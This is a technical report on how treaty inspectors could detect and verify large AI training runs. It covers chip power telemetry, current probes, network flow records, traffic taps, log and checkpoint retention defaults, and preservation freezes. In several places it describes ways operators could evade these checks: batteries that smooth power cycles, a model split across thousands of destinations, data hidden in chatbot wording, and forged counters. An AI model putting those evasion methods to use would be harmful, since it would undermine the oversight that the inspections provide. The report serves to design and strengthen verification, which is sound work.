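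The classifier averaged 95.2% accuracy on workloads disguised in ways it had not seen in training, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest of these. The tests used at most eight chips at a time. Work on thousands of chips might be easier to identify because inspectors could compare the chips' readings, but the same mistake could also appear on every chip. The results also require trustworthy counters, and a privileged operator can reset or forge them, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

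Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. The probe sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even on models absent from its training data.

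The most recognizable part of training was the update to the model's parameters, which inference never includes. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip draws less power during it.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings with four kinds of concealment. The detector caught at least 99% of training under three of them. Under the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a test aimed at the parameter update raised that to at least 98%. Concealment reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

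Taking ten million readings a second with a building meter would be wasteful. Cheerla and Yogarathnam explain that servers' power supplies smooth out the chips' fastest changes, so changes in a whole facility's power can't happen in much less than about 50 milliseconds. The probe therefore has to sit close to the chip, and someone has to open the server to fit it. During an access window, only the operator's staff would be available to do that.

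### Checking work against what the operator declared

A detector doesn't need examples of training to flag it if the operator has declared everything the chips are supposed to do. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, including idle time, inference, and both open and disguised training. The detector learned only from the idle time and inference, then flagged anything that looked different.

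The monitoring system flagged at least 99.9% of the training, including training concealed in five different ways. During a test day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but nearly all of those hours were idle and less than half an hour was inference, so the false-alarm rate at a busy site could be much higher.

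The detector depends on good reference recordings. Incomplete recordings caused it to miss all 188 episodes in one test, though it raised no alarms on the declared inference or idle time. In an exploratory test, recordings from a few minutes of one day led to false alarms on 29% of the same kind of inference from other days. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, with inspectors watching, and then testing the detector with known training.

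A challenge inspection leaves little time for that. Inspectors would need reference recordings made before the request, which they might have for a declared site but not for an undeclared one. An alarm would also mean only that the work differed from the declaration. The detector's alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Declarations might be more useful for estimating the size of a run, since Kimpson notes that the limit on hidden computing tightens sharply if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

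### Other cycles, batteries and power smoothing

Work other than training can also produce a regular cycle in power use. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with similar patterns, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a non-AI program that repeated the same calculation. Each of their classifiers labeled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Large batches of inference could also be mistaken for training. Lawful training could produce the same cycle too, and power readings don't show whether a run has a permit.

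Hardware can produce its own power cycles. The power controller on an A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested cycled at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, a range that includes Dominion's 0.4 hertz. Controllers on separate chips should run out of step, so across 10,000 chips their combined effect would grow only about 100-fold, while a synchronized training cycle would grow 10,000-fold. At that scale, the controllers' cycles probably couldn't be mistaken for those of a large training run.

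Faulty electrical equipment could also be mistaken for training. At a Virginia data center that wasn't training AI models, an unstable UPS caused an oscillation of about 14.7 hertz that lasted two hours. That is far too fast for an ordinary training step, but a meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would show it as a 0.7-hertz cycle, well within the range for training. Averaging over each half-second would remove about 96% of the oscillation, and a fast enough meter would show its true frequency. Two readings a second may be enough in a clean simulation, but inspectors would be wise to take ten or more.

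Batteries and power smoothing create the opposite problem, because they can hide the swings in a training load's power use. A battery can supply extra power during each calculation phase and recharge during each pause, so the site draws nearly constant power from the grid. An operator may install one for an innocent reason, because large swings can disturb the grid. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A 100-megawatt training load whose power fell by 30% in every cycle would probably exceed that limit.

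Moderate smoothing might not matter much. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, electrical equipment that removed half of the cycle barely affected detection, but removing 90% or more near one cycle per second cut detection to between 45% and 63%. They did not simulate a battery large enough to remove the cycle completely. Inspectors could respond to such a battery by metering the power between it and the chips, or by metering the battery itself, because it would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries are inside the racks, inspectors would have to work much closer to the chips.

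### Saved readings and new meters

A freeze should list chip, rack, building, cooling and UPS readings separately, because different systems usually hold them, and it should also cover the utility's copies. For chip data, it should name every saved counter and require the operator to keep the original sampling interval. Many monitoring systems save space by replacing old readings with averages. If one-second readings were replaced with one-minute averages, the operator would still have a file for every day of the run but would lose most of the evidence that the run was training.

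Inspectors will also need to know which racks each meter covers, how it averages readings, and how much its clock differs from the scheduler's. A five-minute clock error could make a job appear to start before its power rose. The operator should leave battery and smoothing settings unchanged unless safety requires a change, and should record any change it makes.

If the site has no fast readings, a treaty could require someone to install a meter as soon as the request arrives. A clamp around an input cable would be enough, and officials might be able to fit one at a substation outside the fence. The meter would need its own storage and a seal against tampering. It could identify a run still in progress or record a sudden change in the site's work during the access window.

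To examine a run that ended ten days earlier, inspectors would need chip readings the operator had already saved or data from a utility recorder that happened to be on the right line.

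## What network flow records show

Network records are the best evidence of which chips exchanged data and whether a model was sent out of the building. Power readings can show that thousands of chips worked in step, but they can't show either of these things. Network records matter most in the first minutes of a freeze, because a trillion-parameter model can be sent out over a fast link in less than three minutes.

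### Four networks in one building

Inside each server, fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink connect the AI chips. The training fabric, or back-end network, connects the servers so that chips in different servers can combine their updates. A storage network carries datasets and checkpoints. The front-end network carries users' requests, remote logins and monitoring data, and the uplink connects it to outside networks.

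*DualPath* (2026) describes the standard NVIDIA design, in which each chip has its own 400-gigabit network card for the training fabric and a separate card of up to 400 gigabits connects the server to storage. But some sites combine networks. Kokolis and colleagues report that storage traffic on Meta's research clusters shares the front-end network with the scheduler. A freeze should therefore list the switches and routers it covers instead of relying on names such as "the storage network".

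| Network | What it carries | Usual records |
|---|---|---|
| Links inside a server | Exchanges between neighboring chips | The chips' byte counters, if software saves them |
| Training fabric | Exchanges between servers | Port counters, and flow records at some Ethernet sites |
| Storage network | Datasets, checkpoints, cached data | Port counters |
| Front end and uplink | Requests, logins, transfers to other sites | Flow records and port counters |

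A port counter is a running total of the bytes or packets that have passed through one socket on a switch. It shows how much data moved but not its source or destination. The switch keeps only the current total, so the counter has no history unless monitoring software regularly saves its value.

The records available from the training fabric depend on its technology. InfiniBand, a specialized network for supercomputers, usually provides only counters. RoCE, the main alternative, sends similar traffic over Ethernet in ordinary internet packets. *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that standard tools can often capture RoCE packets, but inspecting NVLink traffic requires special hardware.

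### What a flow record contains

A flow record summarizes one connection without its content. The router groups packets that have the same addresses, ports and protocol, then counts them. This invented record describes a large transfer shortly after an inspection request at noon:

| Field | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | A storage server in hall 2 | Which machine sent the data |
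| Destination address | A machine in another country | Where the data went |
| Ports | 51844 and 443 | Which service was probably in use (443 usually means encrypted web traffic) |
| Protocol | TCP | How the two machines managed the delivery |
| Start and end | 12:04:10 to 12:06:50 | When the data moved |
| Packets | 1.33 billion | How many pieces the data traveled in |
| Bytes | 2 trillion | How much data moved |
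| Interface | Uplink port 3 | Which cable carried it |

A router normally makes a separate record for each direction of a connection, and a long connection may produce several because the router issues one whenever a timer runs out. Many sites replace internal addresses with a shared public address at the edge of their network. If the router makes its records after that step, inspectors need the address translation log to find out which server sent the data.

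Busy routers often reduce their workload by examining only a sample of packets. A router that examines one packet in a thousand multiplies its counts by a thousand to estimate the total. This works well for large transfers but misses most small ones. A short remote login of 300 packets, in which someone could delete a month of logs, has a 74% chance of leaving no record (0.999³⁰⁰).

### Recognizing training in the fabric

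Training chips exchange data within fixed groups and repeat the same exchange at every step. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this regularity to find training jobs in one minute of flow records from a 2,880-GPU cluster. The method put any two GPUs that exchanged data into the same group, then merged groups that covered exactly the same servers. The merge was necessary because traffic between GPUs in the same server never reaches the switches. The method found 19 jobs, which the users confirmed.

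A burst of traffic marks the end of each training step, so the records also provide a timeline. For a job on 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timeline was within 0.3% of the training software's own measurements. Inspectors could count a run's steps from such a timeline and check the count against the checkpoints. But the test used a platform dedicated to training, so it didn't show whether the method could distinguish training from inference.

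Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured that difference using only byte and packet counters. On two servers with two A100 chips each, training sent one to three gigabytes a second between the servers, while inference sent about ten kilobytes a second. Generating images raised inference traffic to at most 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the chips also caused a large but brief spike, with data moving in only one direction.

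Their models were small enough to fit on one or two chips, so counters alone may be less reliable for large models. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the Chinese company DeepSeek has spread parts of its inference service over groups of 18 servers. The ports in such a group would be busy during inference too. Flow records would still help, because separate copies of a model need to exchange data during training but not during inference.

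### Checkpoint saves and the storage network

Regular bursts of data from the servers to storage are usually checkpoint saves. Beam's pretraining run, for example, would have produced a burst of 7.7 TB about every 15 minutes. Starting an inference service moves data from storage to the chips. Some inference services also save the results of earlier calculations to storage for reuse, but those writes depend on users' requests and should be less regular.

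As with power, the interval between counter readings matters. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek's storage system peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second but averages only three. At that peak rate, saving one of Beam's checkpoints would take just over three minutes. Hourly readings would combine three or four saves into one total, while one-minute readings could show each save separately.

### Training across several sites

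Large flows to another data center may mean that one training run is using both sites. If two sites train a trillion-parameter model together and combine their updates after every step, each site has to send the other 2 TB per step, at two bytes per parameter. With ten-second steps, that requires 1,600 gigabits a second in each direction, which would fill sixteen 100-gigabit links and be easy to see in the flow records.

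Other training methods send much less data between sites. DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, lets each group of chips train separately for many steps before combining the results. If the two sites combined their work only every 500 steps, traffic would average 3.2 gigabits a second in each direction. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test on their two servers, DiLoCo reduced the traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second still stood out clearly from inference traffic, although a busy uplink would make them harder to find.

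Moving a finished model normally produces one large transfer in one direction, while joint training produces repeated exchanges in both. A one-way transfer can have an innocent explanation, such as making a backup or opening an inference service in another region. Flow records from the receiving site could confirm that the data arrived and show which machines received it, so a freeze should extend to that site if the treaty allows.

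Links between sites can also hide which machines are communicating. *ScaleAcross* (2026) examines the use of VXLAN, which wraps each packet inside another, to connect data centers for training. A router that reads only the outer packet would list the two gateways at the ends of the link, not the servers behind them, so inspectors would also need records from the gateways.

### How quickly a model can leave

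The minimum time for a transfer is:

time in seconds = bytes × 8 / link speed in bits per second

Sending a trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights over a 100-gigabit link takes 2 × 10¹² × 8 / 10¹¹ = 160 seconds. Sending its 14 TB checkpoint takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

| What leaves | 10 Gbit/s link | 100 Gbit/s link | 400 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits (0.5 TB) | 7 minutes | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
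| 16-bit weights (2 TB) | 27 minutes | 160 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Full checkpoint (14 TB) | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 5 minutes |

Real transfers take somewhat longer, because packets need headers and the disks at either end may be slower than the link. An operator who took an hour to turn on flow logging could still send the full checkpoint out several times before logging began. Logging at the uplink should therefore already be running when a request arrives. If it isn't, turning it on should be one of the first things the operator is required to do.

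If a model were copied out of the data center, a freeze would preserve a record of when the data left, how much there was and where it went. It would not forbid the transfer, since sending a copy deletes nothing. To keep the model in the building, a treaty would need a separate limit on outgoing traffic.

### What to record in the first minutes

When the request arrives, the operator should immediately:

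- save the byte counter of every external port
- suspend deletion of flow records and start copying new ones to a second system
- save the sampling rates, the address translation log and the list that matches addresses to servers
- leave the routers running, because a restart can reset counters and erase flow records still in memory

Two counter readings can sometimes clear an operator of sending model weights out over the network. If all the external ports together sent 300 GB between the request and the inspectors' entry, 2 TB of weights can't have left through them. The counters need to be large enough not to return to zero between readings. An older 32-bit byte counter does so after 4.3 GB, which a full 100-gigabit link carries in about a third of a second.

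The same check would be useless at a busy inference site. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100-class chips send users about 0.77 gigabits a second at full capacity. At that rate, 10,000 chips would send roughly 325 TB a day. That is more than 160 times the size of the weights, so the total would not reveal whether a copy had left. Inspectors would need flow records to see whether an unusual share went to one destination.

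A 2 TB transfer would still show up in flow records based on sampled packets. At 1,500 bytes per packet, the transfer takes about 1.33 billion packets. A router that samples one in a thousand would pick up about 1.33 million of them, and its estimate of the total would usually be within 0.2%. Sending the data slowly, or over thousands of connections, wouldn't change the expected number of sampled packets.

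Spreading the data over many destinations would work better for the operator. If the operator sent 200 MB to each of 10,000 addresses during a one-day access window, each address would receive about as much data as 800,000 tokens of chatbot output, which is a lot for one person but plausible for a business customer. The sampled records would include the traffic, but inspectors might not recognize it as a model.

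### What encryption and local traffic hide

Encryption hides the content of a transfer but usually leaves the addresses, times and volume visible, so flow records remain useful. An encrypted tunnel can hide more, because the only addresses visible to an outside router are those of the tunnel's two ends. A flow record can't show in either case whether 2 TB of data was a model or a video archive.

Some training traffic never crosses a switch that makes flow records. NVIDIA's NVL72 system connects 72 chips within a rack over NVLink. At 40% utilization, 72 B200s could reach the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 18 days without sending an update over the fabric between racks. Checkpoints might still cross the storage network, unless the operator kept them on disks in the same rack.

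Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that their method may not work for reinforcement learning or for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Both kinds of training can send much less data between servers than pretraining does.

### Taps that fingerprint all traffic

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. They would sit where outside encryption ends and the data center's internal network begins, so the copied data would usually be unencrypted. If the internal network encrypted its traffic too, the operator would have to keep the keys.

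The device would do three things to outgoing traffic:

1. It would overwrite parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as freely chosen port numbers, with random values that both sides had helped generate.
2. It would release packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing couldn't carry a message either.
3. It would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of the content of each group of packets and send only the hashes to the inspectors' side.

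The operator would keep the original data so that inspectors could later check selected parts against their hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fiber, would give the operator a copy of everything the device sent to the inspectors. The operator could then confirm that the device wasn't sending secrets along with the hashes.

Storage would be expensive but manageable. For 100,000 chips serving users at full speed, the paper estimates at most 1,260 petabytes of original data a year, or about 3.5 petabytes for a one-day access window. It estimates that hard drives for the full year's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center.

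The tap's record would be much stronger evidence of content than an ordinary flow log. In the invented example, the flow record shows 2 TB leaving for another country at 12:04. The tap's hashes would let inspectors check whether the file the operator later produced was the one that left. Inspectors would also hold the hashes from the start, while the operator could edit its own flow log. But the tap would hash only packet contents, not headers, so inspectors would still need flow records to find out where the data went.

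Even with this device, an operator could hide data in a chatbot's choice of words, because inspectors can't always reproduce a model's output exactly. A flow log would show only ordinary replies to users. The paper estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, or 432 GB in a one-day access window. That is nearly enough for the trillion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter.

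Nobody has yet built the complete device. The paper's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, a tiny fraction of the capacity of a 100-gigabit link, but existing hardware can perform the separate tasks at full speed, according to the paper. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Cankaya cites 60 devices that capture and timestamp traffic at Deutsche Börse in Frankfurt.

### Why the training fabric is harder to tap

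Uplink taps can't show what the chips send one another, and that traffic is much harder to monitor. In Cankaya's example of a 256-chip unit, the links to other units have a combined capacity of about 205 terabits a second, compared with less than one gigabit a second of traffic to users. Storing all the traffic between units would be impossible, so Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every link and connecting one link at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. Capturing 0.01% of the traffic would still mean processing about 20 gigabits a second, but the operator couldn't predict which exchanges the inspectors would see.

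The splitters divert 5% to 10% of the light, and some short links have almost none to spare. A weaker signal can cause errors, and one slow or failed link can delay an entire training job. Copper cables have no light to split, so a tap has to read the electrical signal and retransmit it, which adds delay and probably requires the manufacturer's help. Cankaya estimates that taps on the optical parts of the training fabric would add 0.2% to 1.5% to the cost of the data center, while taps on the uplink would add about 0.01%, even if it carried 100 times the expected traffic.

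Taps higher up in the fabric would be easier to install, but they would miss traffic that stays below them. Google's largest groups of directly linked TPUs contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one group without sending traffic past a tap between groups. Inspectors would then depend on taps at the storage network and the uplink, which could still record the data going in and the checkpoints coming out.

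## How quickly routine deletion erases the evidence

The records that inspectors would want last from a few minutes to many years, and how long they last has little to do with their value as evidence. Administrators keep records to fix faults and send bills, and delete them to free disk space. A site on default settings might keep the record of a training job forever but lose the job's output within hours. The evidence a freeze can save therefore depends heavily on settings chosen long before the inspection.

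### How records disappear

The simplest mechanism is deletion by age. Prometheus, a free monitoring program that many sites use for chip and server readings, keeps measurements for 15 days by default. It groups readings into blocks and deletes a block only after everything in it has expired. According to Prometheus' *Storage*, a block can span up to a tenth of the retention period, so under the default setting some readings last up to a day and a half longer than 15 days.

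If a site configures Slurm to purge old job records, Slurm counts a job's age from the day it ended. The record of a three-week job therefore disappears all at once, while the chip readings from those three weeks disappear gradually, starting with the first day's.

Other logs have a size limit, and new entries push out the oldest ones. Their lifetime follows from a simple rule:

lifetime = space allowed / rate of writing

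Kubernetes saves what a program prints in up to five files of 10 MiB each, or about 52 million bytes, according to Kubernetes' *Logging Architecture*. A training program that prints 200 bytes every three seconds would fill that space in about nine days. If an engineer turned on detailed debugging messages and the program printed 10,000 bytes a second, the space would fill in 87 minutes. Messages can disappear up to a fifth sooner than these times suggest, because Kubernetes deletes a whole file at a time.

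When system logs have a size limit, busier machines overwrite their old entries sooner. A server that sits idle after a training run may keep its old log for months, but it would gradually overwrite that log if the operator gave it other work.

Monitoring systems may also average old measurements to save space. CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, keeps readings for only three hours if they were taken more than once a minute. It then keeps one-minute values for 15 days, five-minute values for 63 days and hourly values for 15 months. A power cycle that repeats every second would disappear from these records after three hours, but the site's average power would stay on record for over a year.

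Restarts erase records too. By default, Slurm empties a job's output file when the job starts, according to ManKier's copy of the *slurm.conf* manual. Job 7205 in the twelve-record example started four times under the same number, so if its output file was named after that number, only the last attempt's output would remain. Kubernetes keeps the log of just one earlier attempt when a program restarts in place, and deletes all of a pod's logs when it evicts the pod from a server. A run with as many interruptions as Beam's 103 would lose nearly all its local output this way unless the operator copied it elsewhere.

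Finally, cutting the power erases anything that exists only in working memory, such as a checkpoint on its way to disk. Prometheus also writes its newest readings to a recovery log on disk, so they are better protected. The system journal, the main log on many Linux servers, saves ordinary messages to disk every five minutes by default, according to Arch Linux's *journald.conf*. If an administrator has set the journal to use only memory, a restart erases all of it.

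### Default retention periods

Many administrators never change the default settings, so the defaults give a rough idea of what inspectors might find. Slurm's accounting database is off by default. Without it, Slurm drops a finished job from memory after five minutes, leaving little except lines in its text logs. With the database on, Slurm keeps job records forever unless the site sets a limit, which can be as short as a few hours. Slurm doesn't archive the records it purges unless the site has turned archiving on.

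The one-hour limit on Kubernetes events is also a default that administrators can change, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver*. Linux systems usually manage ordinary logs with a program called logrotate. openSUSE's *logrotate.default* (2024) starts a new file every week and keeps four old ones.

Cloud customers often have longer records. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers send their network flow logs to CloudWatch, as AWS's *Publish flow logs to CloudWatch Logs* explains. Logs there never expire by default, though a customer can choose a limit between one day and ten years, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudWatch Agent adds support for Configurable Log Group Retention* (2022). But on HyperPod, Amazon's service for training large models, the logs of Slurm's own programs are limited to 50 MB per file, with two old files kept, according to AWS's *Slurm log rotations*.

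| Record | Default | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records | None unless the site turns on the database; then kept forever | SchedMD, Slurm 26.05 |
| Slurm's list of finished jobs in memory | 5 minutes | ManKier, Slurm 26.05 |
| Logs of Slurm's own programs | Five old files of about 5 MB in the sample settings | ManKier, Slurm 26.05 |
| The same logs on HyperPod | Two old files of about 50 MB | AWS, undated |
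| Kubernetes events | 1 hour | Kubernetes 1.35 |
| Kubernetes audit log | None unless the site turns it on | Kubernetes 1.35 |
| Kubernetes container logs | Five files of 10 MiB per container | Kubernetes 1.36 |
| Chip and server readings in Prometheus | 15 days | Prometheus, 2026 |
| Linux system journal | 10% of the disk, at most 4 GiB; no age limit | Arch Linux, systemd 262.2 |
| Other Linux logs on openSUSE | Four old weekly files | openSUSE, logrotate 3.22.0 |
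| AWS flow logs sent to CloudWatch | Kept forever | AWS, 2022 |
| Server management log | A fixed number of entries | Varies by manufacturer |

The last row refers to the small management computer inside each server, which logs faults, temperature alarms and power-ups even when the main system is off. Some of these computers overwrite the oldest entries when the log fills, while others stop recording until someone clears it.

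An operator that runs its own routers has no equivalent of Amazon's default for flow records. It chooses the software that collects the records and decides how much disk space to give it.

### What sites do in practice

Retention settings vary widely in practice. Nielsen's cluster in Denmark keeps every job record for accounting, but he wanted to keep job scripts for only about seven days, long enough to answer users' questions. He guessed that most sites would have no use for scripts after a few weeks.

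Readings from chips and servers may not last the full 15 days. Virtuozzo, which sells cloud software, ships Prometheus with a seven-day limit, according to its *Configuring retention policy for Prometheus metrics*. Other developers have lengthened a default that was too short for their own work. *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased*, a bug report for the open-source cloud platform StarlingX, says that one hour of events isn't enough to work out what went wrong.

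The settings can also differ from what the software does. In *can't lengthen my jobs log*, Slurm user John Abignail (2020) reported that his job database emptied after about a day, even though he had tried to set it to keep jobs for 12 months. This is one complaint, and the cause may have been a simple mistake, but inspectors should check the oldest surviving entry in each log instead of relying on the settings file.

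A freeze should also cover retention settings. AWS's *How do I determine the cause of my deleted logs* explains that CloudWatch deletes any data older than the current retention limit. An administrator who shortened the limit from a year to a week would therefore delete 51 weeks of logs. During a freeze, the operator should be allowed to lengthen a retention period but not shorten it.

### Which checkpoints last

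Training programs usually keep only the latest few checkpoints, deleting the oldest each time they save a new one. The number kept depends on the software. As of 2025, Hugging Face's Trainer kept every checkpoint unless the user set a limit, PyTorch Lightning kept only one by default, and TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool for training large models, kept the latest ten.

Beam's three-week run saved about 1,900 checkpoints of 7.7 TB each. Keeping them all would take 14.6 petabytes. Keeping the latest ten would take 77 TB but cover only about two and a half hours of the run.

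Many teams compromise by using two schedules. The Allen Institute for AI's training software, OLMo-core, can save temporary checkpoints often, to recover from crashes, and permanent ones less often. Researchers keep the permanent ones to test how the model developed or to start a new branch from an earlier point, as Reflection AI did when it returned to a checkpoint from before Beam's reinforcement learning. Teams that want outsiders to study training, like OPEN-1B's, keep many more. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models.

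Deletion by count stops when the run stops, because no new checkpoints replace the old ones. The last few can then stay on disk until someone needs the space. But many research clusters run a script that deletes files from shared storage once nobody has opened them for a set number of days. The final weights may survive because staff have copied them to the inference servers. The optimizer state is more likely to be lost because inference doesn't need it.

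### A run that ended ten days before the request

Suppose a three-week training run saves a checkpoint every 15 minutes and ends at noon on a Friday. The request for an inspection arrives ten days later, at noon on Monday, 31 days after the run began. Inspectors enter at noon on Tuesday.

The site keeps its Slurm database records indefinitely, one-minute building power readings for a year, flow records for 30 days, and Prometheus readings for 15 days. It rotates its server logs weekly and keeps four old files, with the next rotation due on Monday at midnight. The training software kept only the latest ten checkpoints. A nightly script deletes files that nobody has opened for ten days, and nobody has opened the checkpoints or the job's output since the run ended.

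| Record | Surviving at the request | Lost by entry without a freeze | Gone before the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records | Whole run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Building power, one-minute averages | Whole run | Nothing | Nothing |
| Server logs | Whole run | First 3.5 days | Nothing |
| Flow records | Last 20 days | 1 day | First day |
| Chip readings in Prometheus | Last 5 days | 1 day | First 16 days |
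| Full checkpoints | Last 10 | All 10 | About 2,000 |
| Job output | Last attempt | All of it | Earlier attempts |
| Copies in server memory | None | Nothing | All |

Most of the damage during the access window happens at midnight on Monday, when the clean-up script deletes the checkpoints and the job's output. Without a freeze, the inspectors could still show that thousands of chips worked on one job for three weeks, and four days of chip readings would help them show that the job was training. But they might have nothing to show which model it produced, unless a copy of the weights survived elsewhere. With a freeze, they could load and test the model and rerun up to nine segments of its training.

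The loss from the server logs is partly bad luck. A log that rotates weekly has only about a one-in-seven chance of rotating in a given 24-hour window, but when it does, it deletes the oldest week of entries. Here that week included the first three and a half days of the run.

No freeze could recover the first 16 days of chip readings or the 2,000 earlier checkpoints. If the request had arrived one day after the run ended instead of ten, 14 days of readings from the run would have survived instead of five. The earlier checkpoints would still have been gone, because the training software deleted them during the run.

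Small changes to the settings would also have changed what survived. With Virtuozzo's seven-day limit, no chip readings from the run would have lasted until the request. If the site had purged job records after 12 hours, an interval SchedMD uses as an example, the job's record would have been gone more than nine days before the request. If the clean-up script had deleted files after a week, the ten checkpoints would have been gone too.

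### What to capture first

RFC 3227, a 2002 Internet Engineering Task Force guide to collecting digital evidence, advises investigators to start with whatever will disappear soonest. Its example order is processor and memory contents, temporary files, disks, logs held on other machines, and finally archived copies. The guide also warns against shutting down a computer before collecting the evidence.

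The guide's example order is for a typical computer. At a data center, how long a record lasts depends as much on the settings as on the type of storage. Kubernetes events are stored on disk but last an hour, while a checkpoint in server memory may last all day if nothing replaces it. The operator should therefore rank records by how long each will last at that site.

In the first few minutes, the operator's staff should:

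- suspend every purge, timer and clean-up script that deletes the listed records
- save Slurm's list of recently finished jobs, along with the network counters and any flow records still in router memory
- keep the servers powered on and set aside the newest checkpoint of each running job

Suspending deletion comes first because a few commands can protect months of records. The rest of the work is mostly copying. Within the first few hours, staff should:

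- export the Kubernetes events and keep copying new ones as they appear
- copy detailed measurements before the monitoring system averages them
- make sure that a full checkpoint of each running job has reached permanent storage
- copy the logs with size limits, beginning with the busiest servers

The Slurm database, flow records, Prometheus readings and older server logs should be copied by the end of the first day. Inventory databases, firmware versions, management logs and backups can usually wait for the inspectors, as long as nobody changes them.

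Kubernetes events are worth capturing early even if the suspected run ended days ago, because they record what the operator's staff do during the access window, such as stopping a job or moving it to other machines. Kubernetes deletes events after one hour by default, so inspectors arriving after 24 hours would find only those from the last hour.

Copying the data seems manageable. At a site with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, the system journals would take up at most 5.4 TB, which a 10-gigabit link could carry in about 72 minutes. Staff should copy Prometheus's readings with its snapshot feature, because an ordinary file copy can miss the newest ones, typically up to two hours' worth.

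An operator can't suspend deletion forever, because the disks will fill up. If 15 days of Prometheus readings occupy 80% of a disk, the remaining 20% has room for less than four more days. That is enough for a one-day access window but not for a long dispute over whether to let the inspectors in. Logs with a size limit may have no spare room, so the operator would have to copy old files to another system before the software overwrote them.

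### Keeping records before anyone asks for them

A treaty could avoid much of this loss by setting minimum retention periods that apply all the time. Scher's proposal for continuous recordkeeping would create such a duty for high-risk organizations, but a treaty would also have to say how long the records must last. To cover a whole run, the minimum would be:

retention period = length of the run + time from its end to the request

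The access window doesn't appear in the formula because a freeze would cover it. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization. If other countries needed 60 days to become suspicious and then spent six and a half days on the dispute procedure in MIRI's draft, the site would have to keep its records for about 96 days. Under Prometheus's default retention period, the last chip readings from that run would have expired about seven weeks before the request.

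Some governments already require organizations to keep logs, though for other reasons. STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set* (2025) reproduces a US military security rule that requires the age limit for Kubernetes audit logs to be at least 30 days, partly to provide evidence for investigations. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but the logs covered by the Act describe how people use a finished system, such as one that screens job applicants, not how a developer trained it.

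None of these rules was written to preserve the evidence of a training run. The Chinese rule might cover flow records but not chip readings or checkpoints. The American rule sets the age at which the software may delete a log, but the software could delete it sooner under a separate size limit. A treaty should avoid this weakness by requiring the operator to hold a set number of days of records and letting inspectors at declared sites check the oldest entry from time to time.

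Operators have only weak grounds to object to the cost of keeping most records. Prometheus needs one or two bytes per reading, so saving nine counters from each of 10,000 chips every second for a year would take at most 5.7 TB. That is less than one of Beam's checkpoints, and it would cover every counter that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognize training.

A duty to keep all 14.6 petabytes of checkpoints from a run like Beam's would probably be too expensive to impose on everyone. Keeping one checkpoint a day would take only about 170 TB, but rerunning the training from one to the next would take 128 H100s more than a month. Keeping two neighboring checkpoints from each day would be better, because it would give inspectors 22 short segments to rerun, though it would double the storage. The treaty's agency should choose each pair at random after the day's training ends, since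 an operator that knew the choice in advance could prepare those segments and fabricate the rest.

The privacy objection is stronger. Flow records show who connected to a chatbot and when, and a program's logs may contain users' questions. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years. The court accepted the aim of fighting serious crime, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no link to any crime. European privacy law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, so an operator could face conflicting duties unless the treaty's rule had the force of law.

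A standing duty could avoid most of this conflict by covering only records of the machines, such as job records, chip and power readings, and traffic between servers. Records of users' connections are harder to exclude, because an operator could send out a model in small pieces that look like ordinary replies. One compromise would be to keep detailed records of those connections for a few weeks and only daily totals per destination after that, with the addresses of individual users removed. Inspectors could still find a large transfer to a single data center months later, but they would probably miss a model that had left in 10,000 pieces.

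## What halting jobs would cost, and what preserving without a halt would cost

Halting jobs would idle the chips, which at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $7 million a day. A preservation freeze lets the chips keep working, and keeping each day's records would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. But preserving records can't stop a prohibited run from continuing.

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It already includes a shutdown rule. Under Article VII, if the treaty's agency decides that its methods can't provide enough assurance about how a site is using its AI hardware, the site must power the hardware off. Inspectors or approved instruments then confirm that it stays off. This rule is part of the continuous monitoring of declared facilities, and the article on challenge inspections has no equivalent for the access window.

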